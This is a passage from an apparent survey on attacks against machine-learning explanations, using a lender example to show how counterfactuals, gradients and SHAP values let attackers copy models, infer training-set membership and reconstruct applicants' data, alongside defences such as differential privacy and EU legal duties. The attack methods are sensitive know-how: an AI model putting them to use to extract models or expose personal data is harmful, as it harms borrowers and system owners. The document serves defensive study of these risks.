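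| Attack | With explanations | Without explanations | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching gradients on MNIST | 95% accuracy, 10 queries | 95% accuracy, 1,000 queries | None |
| MEGEX on CIFAR-10 | 81% accuracy, 2.5 million queries | 81% accuracy, 20 million queries | Minor, because the training was closely matched |
| Counterfactuals on Adult | 93% fidelity, 1,000 queries | 81% fidelity, 8,059 queries | The choice of records and the balance of classes |
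| AUTOLYCUS on Adult | 93.7% fidelity, 1,000 queries | 100% fidelity, 18,323 queries | The whole method, and the records the attacker starts with |

The gradient experiments and DTMEA isolate the explanation's contribution best. Wang and colleagues also trained all their surrogates with the same architecture and settings, so their results are good evidence that counterfactuals help when the attacker can make few queries. The comparisons with PathFinding do not isolate the explanation's contribution, because PathFinding is a different algorithm and uses extra information. It needs the service to reveal which leaf, or final group, of the tree each input falls into, while AUTOLYCUS and the attack by Khouna and colleagues do not.

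### Five ways to obtain an explanation

A service can withhold explanations from an attacker only if it controls how the attacker gets them. Oksuz and colleagues identify five ways an attacker can get explanations, which apply to attacks on personal data as well as to model copying.

| Route | How the attacker gets the explanation | Example for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Released by the target | The service returns it in reply to the attacker's query | A rival applies for a loan and receives a counterfactual |
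| Derived by the attacker | The attacker calculates it from predictions or a surrogate | A rival runs LIME on the lender's scores |
| Secondary disclosure | Somebody else's explanation is shared, leaked or stolen | An applicant posts a refusal letter online |
| Privileged access | The attacker uses information from training or debugging | A contractor reads the lender's internal reports |
| Released global artifact | The owner publishes an explanation of the whole model | The lender publishes a short rule list that imitates its model |

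Nearly all of the 13 extraction attacks in the survey rely on explanations that the target releases. One exception is XaMEA, which kept part of its advantage when the attacker computed the explanations itself. An attack could therefore still work with explanations switched off, but it would need more queries. If the lender stopped releasing LIME explanations, for example, the rival would need 5,000 queries to compute a single one with 5,000 samples.

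The other routes can also help an attacker copy the model. If the lender used straight-line distances and its counterfactuals ended exactly on the boundary, one leaked letter that included the applicant's details would reveal the boundary. A published rule list is already an approximate copy, and the more closely it matches the model, the more the lender has disclosed.

### Making explanations less precise

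The lender could replace the gradient with a statement such as "debt counted most against you". Many formulas would fit that statement, so the rival would learn little from it. It might be enough for an applicant but not for a developer looking for faults.

Small changes to a detailed explanation offer less protection. Averaging gradients with SmoothGrad made almost no difference to the attacks by Milli and colleagues. MEGEX worked less well with such processed gradients on CIFAR-10, but they still helped the attacker on two other datasets. Another defence in the survey slightly altered image explanations and reduced the accuracy of the copies by less than one percentage point. An attacker who can repeat a query may also be able to average out random noise.

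The lender could make its boundary harder to locate by giving less precise counterfactuals, such as telling the refused applicant to reduce debt to 0.33 instead of 0.375, but the applicant would then have to pay off more than necessary. In one experiment, generating counterfactuals with differential privacy lowered the fidelity of copies towards the level reached without counterfactuals, and the counterfactuals kept some of their usefulness.

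### Limiting queries

A limit on queries works best against attacks that need many queries. Suppose the lender allows 100 per account. An attacker who needed 8,059 predictions would have to open 81 accounts, but one who needed 250 counterfactuals for a fidelity of about 92% would need only three. If the model is a linear formula and the explanation includes its gradient, a limit can't prevent copying because one query is enough.

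Monitoring for suspicious behaviour becomes harder for the same reason. Aïvodji and colleagues note that the queries in their attack can resemble those of ordinary users, and that an attacker can spread them over several identities. The attacker also chooses all the queries in advance, so no query depends on an earlier reply, a pattern that could reveal the attack. AUTOLYCUS and the attack on decision trees do base each query on the previous reply, which might make them easier to detect.

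Limiting each user's total computation helps protect availability, but it would do little to stop an attacker from copying a model with gradients, because gradients take little computation to produce. A limit that protects confidentiality would have to account for how much each reply reveals about the model.

### Watermarking the copy

A watermark is a hidden pattern that lets an owner recognise a copy of their model. It does not prevent extraction, but it may deter someone who plans to sell the copy. *Watermarking Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) adds watermarks to the counterfactuals that attackers use as training data, instead of reducing the quality of those counterfactuals.

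The owner must be able to query the suspected copy to check for the pattern. Aïvodji and colleagues point out that watermarks are therefore ineffective against an attacker who only uses the copy privately. For example, a dishonest loan applicant could test false applications on a copy of the lender's model, then submit only the one most likely to succeed.

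## How do explanations expose personal data?

Explanations can expose personal data about the people whose records the system handles. For the lender, these are the past borrowers whose records trained the model and the applicants whose records it scores. Membership inference attacks determine whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Inversion attacks reconstruct a record, or one attribute of it, and can target either borrowers or applicants.

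### Measuring membership inference

Being in a dataset can be sensitive in itself. *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy* (Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a study of people with particular heart conditions. Anyone who learns that a person took part also learns about that person's health. The attacker already has the person's record and wants to know whether it was used to train the model.

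These attacks usually exploit overfitting, in which a model performs better on its training records than on new ones. The attacker scores each candidate record and flags those that pass a threshold as likely training records. To choose the threshold, the attacker can train a shadow model on similar data to imitate the target. Because the attacker knows which records trained the shadow model, they can compare its outputs for those records with its outputs for others.

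The true-positive rate is the share of training records that the attack flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of other records that it flags by mistake. The AUC (area under the curve) summarises the two rates over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random training record scores higher than a random record from outside the training data. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

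An attack can do serious harm even if its AUC is close to 0.5. Suppose it recognises 100 of 10,000 past borrowers with certainty and guesses about everyone else. Its AUC is only 0.505, but it exposes 100 people. This exposure is clearer when the false-positive rate is held low. If the attacker accepts 10 false alarms among 10,000 outsiders, a rate of 0.1%, the attack correctly flags about 110 borrowers, while guessing would correctly flag 10. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel, 2022) therefore uses the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate as its main measure.

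### Smaller attributions for training records

The attributions themselves can indicate whether a record was in the training data. The gradient of the lender's probability p is p(1 − p) times the weights. That factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.0099 when p is 0.99, so the gradient is about 25 times smaller for the more confident prediction. Training tends to make a model confident about its training records, so a small gradient suggests membership.

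Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, based an attack on this difference. For an explanation φ, they calculate

Var(φ) = Σ (φᵢ − φ̄)²

where φ̄ is the average attribution, and flag the record if the result is below a threshold. They tested the attack on six datasets. It succeeded on shopping histories and Texas hospital stays, where the models had overfitted: accuracy was 100% on training records and 75% on new ones for the shopping data, and 98% and 52% for the hospital data. It failed on census records and diabetes patients, where the two accuracies were nearly equal.

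The attack also failed on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so overfitting alone was not enough for it to succeed. Gradients varied so much between images that the variation hid any difference due to membership. In tests on artificial data, the membership signal was almost absent with fewer than about 100 features and appeared with 1,000 to 10,000.

When the attacker also knew the model's loss on each record, which requires knowing the correct label, the explanation added nothing. The attack therefore matters most when the service returns only a decision and an explanation, or when the attacker doesn't know the correct label.

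Attacks on SmoothGrad and LIME did no better than guessing. Shokri and colleagues suggest that the unrealistic inputs these methods rely on hide the model's memorisation. They regard this as a flaw in the explanations, which should reflect that a model has memorised a record. But the LIME tests used only 1,000 training records each, and even the gradient attack failed on the shopping data at that size.

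### The distance to the counterfactual

Training also tends to push the decision boundary away from the training records. The distance from a person's record to its counterfactual approximates the distance to that boundary, so a long distance suggests that the record was in the training data. Pawelczyk and colleagues showed that an attacker can use this distance with only one counterfactual per person and no access to the model's predictions.

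A fixed threshold works poorly because some people are far from approval under any model. In a more refined version of the attack, the attacker trains many shadow models on other people's data and measures how far a borrower is from the counterfactual in each. Suppose the distance exceeds 0.25 in only 1% of these models. Using 0.25 as the threshold for that borrower then gives a false-positive rate of 1%. If the lender's counterfactual is 0.30 away, the attacker flags the borrower as a member of the training data.

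Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this version on neural networks, each trained on 5,000 records from HELOC (home equity loans), Adult (census data), or Diabetes (hospital records). They generated counterfactuals with the gradient search of Wachter and colleagues, a random search, and CCHVAE, a generative model designed to produce realistic records.

| Dataset | Counterfactual method | AUC | True-positive rate at 1% false positives |
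|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | Gradient search | 0.583 | 1.35% |
| HELOC | Random search | 0.503 | 3.72% |
| HELOC | CCHVAE | 0.679 | 5.13% |
| Adult | All three | 0.499–0.510 | 0.95–1.58% |
| Diabetes | Gradient and random search | 0.505 | 1.13–1.59% |

On Adult and Diabetes, the attack was close to guessing. On HELOC, it identified nearly three times as many borrowers with the random search as with the gradient search at the low false-positive rate. The AUC can therefore be misleading, since it made the random search look safe and the gradient search look risky.

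With CCHVAE, the attack flagged 5.13% of the training records and 1% of the others. If half the candidates were past borrowers, about 84% of the people flagged would be in the training data. If only one candidate in ten were a past borrower, the figure would drop to about 36%, so the attacker's confidence depends on how the candidates were chosen.

The attack on CCHVAE worked only after Pawelczyk and colleagues reversed its rule and flagged people who were unusually close to their counterfactuals. They argue that generative models tend to produce records resembling their training data, and that this outweighed the effect of the boundary. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) connects counterfactuals with attacks on synthetic data, which can also resemble real records too closely.

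Distance attacks were much stronger on artificial data with many features. For linear models with thousands of features, they outperformed attacks that knew the model's loss. The real datasets had fewer than 50 features, which may be one reason the attacks were weak on them. In a study of brain recordings cited by Oksuz and colleagues, adding counterfactuals raised an attack's accuracy from 58% to 77%.

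### Disturbing the features that matter

An explanation can also guide further queries. In *Please Tell Me More*, Liu, Wu and colleagues start with an attribution map of an image and remove the most important pixels in stages, recording how the model's confidence falls. They fill each gap with a weighted average of the surrounding pixels so that the image still looks fairly natural. They then repeat the process, starting with the least important pixels.

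The model's confidence usually falls faster for training images when the most important pixels are removed first. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model relies more on a few key features of images it trained on. The difference remained even among images that the model classified almost perfectly, where attacks based on loss could not separate training images from others. A neural network learns to recognise the pattern from a shadow model, using the changes in confidence, the loss and the image's class.

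The table gives true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The last column covers seven explanation methods, including SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. CINIC-10 extends CIFAR-10 with more images, and GTSRB contains traffic signs.

| Dataset | Older attacks, predictions only | New attack, no explanations | New attack, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.2–0.5% | 3.9% | 4.3–5.2% |
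| CIFAR-10 | 0–0.2% | 0.6% | 1.0–1.3% |
| CINIC-10 | 0.2–0.5% | 0.5% | 1.8–2.2% |
| GTSRB | 0.1–0.2% | 0.6% | 0.6–1.4% |

On CIFAR-100, the new attack was about ten times as effective as the older ones, but most of the improvement did not come from explanations. The version without them removed patches of similar pixels instead and still reached 3.9%, probably because it queried the model many times for each image. But on CINIC-10, nearly all the improvement came from the explanations. The marginal leakage of the same attack, meaning the difference that the explanation makes, can therefore vary greatly between datasets. The comparison is imperfect because the two versions removed different parts of the image.

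Oksuz and colleagues give 2.2% to 3.7% as the representative result on CIFAR-100, but those figures come from another test, in which the attacker used explanations of a shadow model instead of the target. The attack achieved 3.9% without any explanations, so inaccurate explanations seem to have made it less successful.

A defence that protects only the predictions leaves the explanations exposed. MemGuard adds noise to a model's confidence scores to hinder membership attacks. When Liu and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-100 model protected by MemGuard, they still identified 2.3% to 2.6% of the training images at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

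### Explanations that contain training records

Some explanations show real training records, so an attacker doesn't need statistical inference. For example, explanations based on influence functions can list the training records that most influenced a prediction. A training record often strongly influences its own prediction, so an attacker can submit a candidate record and check whether the list includes it.

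Shokri and colleagues also tried to recover the entire training set this way. Random queries soon stopped revealing new records because a few unusual records dominated the explanations. Their algorithm looked for inputs on which the records already found had little influence. It recovered almost the whole dataset when the data had many features. Members of minorities were at particular risk because unusual records tend to have more influence.

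Müssener and colleagues compared attacks on seven explanation methods, using three types of model trained on heart disease and census data. Half the candidate records in the membership tests came from the training data.

- Nearest neighbours: this method explains a prediction by showing the most similar training records. A training record is its own nearest neighbour, so the attack was 100% accurate.
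- DiCE: the owner can restrict this method to real training records so that its counterfactuals are realistic. The attacker requests counterfactuals for the candidate, then counterfactuals for those, and checks whether the candidate comes back. Accuracy was above 60% in every test.
- SHAP: the attack requires a published dependence plot, which shows a SHAP value for every training record. The attacker looks for points that exactly match the candidate's values. Accuracy was high in every test.
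- Partial dependence: the plot's points may lie at the exact values found in the training data. If all of a candidate's values appear, the attacker infers membership. This worked on the heart disease data when it contained many distinct numbers, but was close to guessing on the census data.

The attack's 60% accuracy against DiCE understates the harm. Any record that DiCE returns must be in the training data, so the attack's only errors are members it misses. With equal numbers of members and non-members, 60% accuracy means the attacker identified 20% of the training records with certainty.

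Whether a partial dependence plot exposes personal data depends on how the owner draws it. The lender's plot in the first section used evenly spaced values, such as 0.1 and 0.2, so it would not reveal any borrower's exact debt.

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot draws a separate line for each record instead of averaging them. Müssener and colleagues found that an attacker can reconstruct records from these lines. For example, a past borrower might have the feature values (0.5, 0.6, 0.5), and the lender might publish one plot per feature, with points at values that occur in its files.

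| Plot | Scores along this borrower's line |
|---|---|
| Income | −0.18 at 0.5, −0.12 at 0.6, 0 at 0.8 |
| Debt | −0.02 at 0.4, −0.18 at 0.6 |
| Years | −0.18 at 0.5, −0.10 at 0.9 |

Each line must include the borrower's real score, and −0.18 is the only score that appears in all three. The attacker finds −0.18 in each line and reads off an income of 0.5, a debt of 0.6 and 0.5 for years in the job. The attacker has to know which lines belong to the same borrower, and the attack fails if more than one score appears in all of them. The attack recovered a large share of the records from neural networks, few from random forests and none from decision trees, whose predictions were all 0 or 1.

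An attacker can also recognise a real borrower in a counterfactual from details such as age, occupation and postcode, and learn the borrower's income and debt. Goethals and colleagues call this an explanation linkage attack. They propose k-anonymous counterfactuals, whose identifying details are general enough to fit at least k people. This makes the advice less precise, because some values in a broad range might not lead to approval.

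### Working back from a report to the applicant

Inversion can expose an applicant who has never been in the training data. Suppose someone obtains the refused applicant's explanation without the application itself, perhaps from a leaked file. The contributions are 0.30, −0.48 and 0.10. An attacker who has already worked out the lender's weights can divide each contribution by its weight:

0.30 / 0.6 = 0.5, −0.48 / −0.8 = 0.6, 0.10 / 0.2 = 0.5

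These are the applicant's income, debt and years in the job. If the lender used a baseline other than zero, the attacker would add the baseline value to each result. Toma and Kikuchi, whose work Oksuz and colleagues discuss, showed that an attacker can always reconstruct the inputs exactly in this way from the exact Shapley values of a linear regression.

Rounding would give less protection to the features that matter more to the decision. If the lender rounded each contribution to the nearest 0.1, the attacker would know the debt to within about 0.06 but the years only to within 0.25, because the same rounding error is divided by a smaller weight for the years.

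Most models have no simple set of weights, so the attacker has to learn from examples how explanations relate to inputs. According to Oksuz and colleagues, Luo and colleagues did this by submitting their own inputs, collecting the Shapley values, and learning to predict the inputs from them. They then used the same method to predict other people's inputs from their explanations. They tested it on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. Neural networks were generally the most vulnerable. Important features were easier to recover, as in the rounded example.

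Protecting the training data would not stop these attacks. Differential privacy during training, for example, limits what the model reveals about past borrowers, but these attacks use the applicant's own report, which contains the private information. The lender would have to protect that report as carefully as the application.

### Reconstructing images and hidden attributes

An explanation can reveal the outline of a private input image. In *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained networks to reconstruct images from predictions and explanations. A saliency map shows where each important region is, and Oksuz and colleagues report that the reconstructions were better when the attacking network kept this layout. Providing separate heatmaps for several classes increased the risk further.

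Some of these attacks worked without an explanation from the target. The attacker trained a model to produce a substitute explanation from the target's prediction, then used that explanation in the reconstruction.

An attacker may want to learn just one attribute, such as race or sex. Duddu and Boutet, in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, trained a classifier to predict such attributes from feature attributions. The attack worked better with explanations alone than with predictions alone, and adding predictions to the explanations did not improve it. Oksuz and colleagues add that the attack also worked when the model did not use the sensitive attribute, because other features were correlated with it. For example, if women in the lender's data tended to have spent less time in their current job, the contribution of years in the job would be a clue to an applicant's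 gender.

A high success rate doesn't prove a leak. If 90% of applicants were men, an attacker could be right 90% of the time by always guessing "man". The relevant measure is again the marginal leakage. Average errors can also mislead. A blurry reconstruction of a face may still identify the person, and a small average error across a financial record may hide whether the attacker recovered a debt exactly or got it badly wrong.

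### Which explanations leak most?

Explanations that return training records are the clearest danger. The evidence on other methods is inconsistent. *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) made the broadest comparison, with 15 methods and three image datasets. Its membership attack used only the explanations, not the model's predictions. The table gives the attack's true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives for eight of the methods, before and after *DeepLeak*'s mitigations. Anchors are if-then rules sufficient to keep a prediction the same, ProtoDash selects representative examples, and deconvolution is a variant of the gradient.

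| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 45.4% → 14.2% | 43.3% → 20.0% | 80.8% → 0% |
| ProtoDash | 14.9% → 0% | 14.9% → 0% | 53.0% → 0% |
| Deconvolution | 16.1% → 0.2% | 48.5% → 0.8% | 5.8% → 0% |
| Integrated gradients | 4.9% → 0.3% | 16.4% → 4.0% | 43.5% → 15.9% |
| LIME | 10.3% → 0.1% | 10.3% → 1.1% | 21.5% → 0.1% |
| SHAP | 5.0% → 0% | 11.8% → 0.1% | 28.8% → 0.3% |
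| Grad-CAM | 1.0% → 0% | 6.8% → 0.3% | 0.4% → 0% |
| Occlusion | 1.1% → 0.1% | 0.6% → 0.2% | 0.5% → 0.2% |

Ben Hmida and colleagues conclude that gradient-based methods are the most vulnerable. Their measurements only partly support this, since Anchors, which does not use gradients, leaked the most on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB.

Ben Hmida and colleagues' results also differ from earlier work. They found that LIME exposed 10% to 22% of the training images, while Shokri and colleagues found that it revealed nothing. One likely reason is that Shokri and colleagues used only the variance of the attributions, on small tabular datasets, whereas Ben Hmida and colleagues trained a classifier on the whole explanation. Grad-CAM was among the safest methods in Ben Hmida and colleagues' comparison but among the more useful ones for Liu and colleagues' attack. Its coarse heatmap may contain little information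 about membership but still show an attacker which pixels to remove.

Liu and colleagues also observed that explanation methods that identified important pixels more accurately tended to leak more. The differences were small, and Oksuz and colleagues caution against a general rule, because an attack may need different details from those that make an explanation useful to people.

The *DeepLeak* figures are best read as a worst case. Ben Hmida and colleagues ran each attack with 20 random seeds and reported the best result. The attacker's data also overlapped with the target's training data. When they removed the overlap on CIFAR-10, the rate for LIME fell from 10.3% to 4.6%, although the rates for some other methods rose slightly. The choice of outsiders used to train the attack mattered even more. When the outsiders came from the same distribution as the training images, the attack identified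 at most about 0.5% of members for any of the seven methods tested.

### Reducing what an explanation reveals

Ben Hmida and colleagues used different mitigations for different explanation methods. For methods with adjustable settings, they searched for settings that leaked less, such as dividing an image into fewer, larger regions before calculating SHAP values. For the others, they altered the finished explanation by limiting extreme attributions, setting very small ones to zero, and then adding random noise. They report that the mitigations reduced leakage by 46.5% to 95% and reduced utility by at most 3.3% on average.

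Utility here means stability, measured by how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. This does not measure whether the explanation is correct or helpful, since an explanation that was identical for every input would be perfectly stable but useless.

An explanation can be stable and still leave out useful information. Suppose the lender limits every contribution to between −0.3 and 0.3 and sets anything smaller than 0.15 in magnitude to zero. Before the lender adds any noise, the refused applicant's explanation changes from (0.30, −0.48, 0.10) to (0.30, −0.30, 0). It no longer shows that debt mattered more than income, which the applicant would probably want to know.

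The altered explanation would also make inversion harder, though not impossible. Dividing by the weights still gives the correct income of 0.5. An attacker who knew the limits could work out that the debt was at least 0.375 and that years in the job was below 0.75. Noise would make these figures less exact, but Ben Hmida and colleagues tested their mitigations only against membership inference and offer no formal guarantee of privacy.

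## Can one system be protected on all three counts?

No single defence covers integrity, availability, and privacy and confidentiality, so a system's owner has to combine several, some of which conflict. Adding noise to protect privacy can make explanations less useful, and withholding explanations to protect secrets denies them to the people who need them. Withholding them may also be unlawful in the European Union.

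### A limit on what one record can change

The mitigations in *DeepLeak* add noise without a formal guarantee of privacy. Differential privacy provides one, by limiting how much any one record can change the output of a randomised procedure M. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger privacy. The number δ allows for cases where the limit fails, and is often one in 100,000 or less.

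Suppose the lender's constant, −0.1, is the average gap across 1,000 past borrowers, as in the section on availability. If the lender limits every gap to between −1 and 1, changing one record moves the average by at most 0.002. The lender then adds random noise with a typical size of 0.002/ε. For ε = 1, the noise is typically 0.002, which would affect very few decisions. For ε = 0.01, it is typically 0.2, more than the 0.18 points by which the refused applicant missed approval.

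The guarantee also limits membership inference. If δ is negligible, an attack's true-positive rate can be at most e^ε times its false-positive rate. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the limit is 2.7% for ε = 1 and 20% for ε = 3. For ε = 5 it is above 99%, so the guarantee offers almost no protection, although real attacks may achieve far less.

Neural networks usually get this protection from an algorithm called DP-SGD. At each training step, it limits the size of each record's gradient, averages the gradients and adds noise. Explanations computed only from the finished model have the same guarantee, because further processing cannot reveal more about the training data. Oksuz and colleagues point out that the guarantee does not cover other private records an explanation method uses, such as SHAP's background data. It also does not stop someone from copying the model.

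Limiting each record's influence should also help against poisoning. One false record could move the lender's constant by only 0.002, but 100 false records with a gap of −1 would still move it from −0.1 to −0.19.

### Noise in training or on the explanation

*Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Dara and colleagues, 2025) compared protections at three stages: training models on synthetic data, training them with DP-SGD, and adding noise to the finished explanations. The attacker tried to infer two attributes, such as sex and race, from explanations alone. The tests covered four datasets and four explanation methods (integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, SHAP and LIME).

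| Protection | Tests in which the attack became less successful | Change in model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic training data | 48% | From +3 to −12 percentage points |
| DP-SGD, with ε from 0.01 to 5 | 44% | From −6 to −37 percentage points |
| Noise on the explanation | 93% | None |

In the best case, adding noise to the explanation reduced the attack's success by 49%, to near the level of guessing. DP-SGD made the attack more successful in over half the tests, and lowering ε did not help.

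This makes sense because DP-SGD protects past borrowers, not the applicant whose report the attacker reads. If the lender secretly subtracts 0.2 from every woman's score, gender contributes −0.2 for a woman and 0 for a man, measured from zero. Private training might change the −0.2 to −0.15, but anyone who saw the contribution could still tell whether the applicant was a woman or a man. Adding noise to the contribution itself would make this harder to tell.

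The DP-SGD results are also weak evidence about models people would use, because on all four datasets the privately trained models were little or no more accurate than a model that always gives the most common answer.

Allana and colleagues measured explanation quality by faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches the model's behaviour. Their three measures mostly stayed near their original values, although noise lowered one of them for SmoothGrad on two datasets. These results do not show that an applicant would find the noisy explanations equally useful. Suppose the lender adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the refused applicant's contributions of 0.30, −0.48 and 0.10. The last contribution, for years in the job, has a 31% chance of becoming negative, in which case the explanation would wrongly show that those years had counted against the applicant.

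### Counterfactuals from a private model

*Explanations Leak* (Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether DP-SGD still protects training records when the service also returns counterfactuals. The attacker trained shadow models to recognise records from the training data. One dataset contained 14,980 brainwave readings for predicting whether a person's eyes were open.

| Privacy budget | Model accuracy | Attack accuracy without counterfactuals | Attack accuracy with counterfactuals |
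|---|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 96% | 58% | 77% |
| ε = 10 | 90% | 57% | 68% |
| ε = 5 | 88% | 38% | 74% |
| ε = 3 | 87% | 27% | 79% |
| ε = 1 | 82% | 26% | 43% |

Counterfactuals helped the attacker at every privacy budget. At ε = 3, they cancelled all the benefit of private training. One likely reason is that the counterfactual generator also learned from the training records, without added noise, so the model's privacy guarantee did not cover it.

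The attack accuracies are hard to interpret on their own. An attacker who was right only 26% of the time could reverse every answer and be right 74% of the time. Members probably outnumbered outsiders among the candidates, in which case an attack that missed most members would have low accuracy. The difference between the last two columns is more informative than either column.

Private training barely affected the counterfactuals. The average distance between a record and its counterfactual stayed between 5.78 and 6.22 for all four privacy budgets. Ezzeddine and colleagues did not test whether people found the counterfactuals useful.

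They also tried training on fewer records, since a person whose record the model never used cannot be exposed as a member of the training set. In one test with ε = 3, counterfactuals reduced the share of hidden training records from 54% to 14%. When unused records were also counted as protected, the share fell from 66% to 36%. The second measure makes the system look safer but is less informative about the people at risk.

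### Noise in the counterfactual generator

The owner can instead make the generator private. In *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations*, Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano (2024) did this to hinder model copying. They added noise to the gradients when training the generator, a neural network that turns an input into a counterfactual. The attacker submitted up to 1,000 random inputs and trained a surrogate on the replies.

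On a credit dataset of 150,000 applicants, surrogates trained on 50 to 200 ordinary counterfactuals agreed with the target on 83% to 87% of inputs. With private counterfactuals, agreement fell to between 60% and 75%. Over the full range of queries, private counterfactuals helped the attacker little more than predictions alone did on this dataset and a card fraud dataset. On a house price dataset, they helped less than predictions alone.

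The protection had a drawback. The table shows how much each counterfactual raised the probability of the desired outcome and the total size of the changes it recommended.

| Dataset | Rise in probability, ordinary → private | Size of changes, ordinary → private |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | 0.243 → 0.121 | 24.6 → 17.0 |
| Card fraud | 0.700 → 0.445 | 35.3 → 10.5 |
| House prices | 0.633 → 0.678 | 3.9 → 1.0 |

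Smaller changes are normally better because they take less effort. But on the first two datasets, the private counterfactuals also did less to change the outcome, so an applicant might follow the advice and still be refused. On house prices, both measures improved.

The private counterfactuals for the credit data were also about as unrealistic as the random inputs. This helps confidentiality, because ordinary counterfactuals moved the attacker's meaningless inputs closer to the real data. The experiment did not show what real applicants would receive, and it tested only one level of noise.

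Differential privacy seems to have protected the model from copying here because the noise made the generator worse at crossing the decision boundary. It does not guarantee this protection, since a private generator that located the boundary accurately would still help an attacker copy the model.

### Does robustness expose the training data?

Adversarial training protects explanations well against altered inputs, but it may weaken privacy. It trains a model to give the same answer under any small change to a training record, which pushes the decision boundary away from those records. If the boundary moves farther from past borrowers than from other people, adversarial training strengthens the distance signal that Pawelczyk and colleagues' attack uses.

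The size of the effect should depend on how well robustness carries over to new records. A model that was equally robust on training records and new ones would give the attacker no extra signal. Hahnemann and colleagues compared robust training methods on accuracy and heatmaps, so their work does not settle the question.

Combining adversarial training with DP-SGD might reduce the leak, since DP-SGD limits what the model learns from any one record. But each method lowers accuracy even on its own.

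### Can privacy noise hide a false explanation?

Noise makes a false explanation harder to recognise because accurate explanations would also vary. Suppose the lender adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every contribution, and secretly reports debt as 0.1 less harmful than it was. The true contribution of debt for the refused applicant is −0.48, but an honest lender's noise could easily produce a report of −0.38. An auditor who could recalculate the true contributions for 100 applicants would find the deception easily, because if the lender were honest, the average of the 100 errors would typically be within about 0.01 of zero.

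Noise therefore protects a dishonest owner mainly against individual applicants, who see only one report. It would also help backdoors that display a random-looking pattern, since an analyst used to noisy explanations would have less reason to investigate. An owner who controls the noise could also redraw it until the result was convenient. Committing to a random number in advance, as in *ExpProof*, would prevent that.

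Pachl and colleagues suggest using digital signatures to show that nobody has altered an explanation. A signature works on noisy explanations too, because the lender signs the version it sends. It would reveal whether an outsider changed the explanation later, but the lender can also sign a false explanation.

Auditing also conflicts with privacy. Giving the auditor the full records would prevent a biased sample like the one in Laberge and colleagues' scenario, but would expose the borrowers' data to one more organisation.

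### Withholding explanations

An owner who returns only decisions, without explanations, removes the most direct way to attack the system. But attacks still work when attackers build their own explanations, and withholding explanations does nothing about reports that have already leaked.

Legitimate users lose much more. The refused applicant cannot practically run thousands of queries to reconstruct the reasons, so the policy harms them in the same way as a successful availability attack. It also prevents them from noticing that the lender's reasons are false.

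A compromise is to give different people different amounts of detail. Pachl and colleagues recommend deciding what each group needs before choosing an explanation method, and restricting detailed explanations to authorised staff. The lender's developers could see gradients, while applicants received a single counterfactual. This reduces the leakage but doesn't prevent it, because even one counterfactual can reveal a linear boundary.

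### The legal duty to explain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting" and argued that trade secrets protected the rest.

The explanation also seemed to be false. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information the woman received showed very good credit, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she was not creditworthy. The case therefore involved both the integrity of an explanation and the company's wish for confidentiality.

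The Court ruled that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data in an automated decision. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would suffice. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

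This partly reconciles transparency with confidentiality. The lender does not have to publish its weights, but the Court suggested a form of explanation that is essentially a counterfactual, and attackers can use counterfactuals to copy models. The judgment did not consider noise, but a lender might find it hard to defend a private counterfactual as an account of what it actually did if meeting the counterfactual's conditions would not lead to approval.

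If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because the competing interests must be balanced case by case.

The same procedure could ease the conflict over auditing. An expert in the Austrian case proposed giving the woman a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's explanation. A court could examine those records without showing them to her.

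The right is limited to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, and it belongs to the person whose data the company used. A rival who only wanted to study the lender's model could not rely on the right, but could apply for a loan and, if refused, ask for an explanation.

### Security and explanation in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires both security and explanation for high-risk systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning, inputs designed to cause errors, and attacks on confidentiality. Article 86 gives people significantly affected by a decision the right to a clear explanation of the system's role in it and the decision's main elements.

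Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It would matter most when a loan officer makes the final decision using the model's score, since the GDPR right covers fully automated decisions. The lender must comply with both articles, protecting the model while still explaining the refusal.

The security duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as the lender's, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

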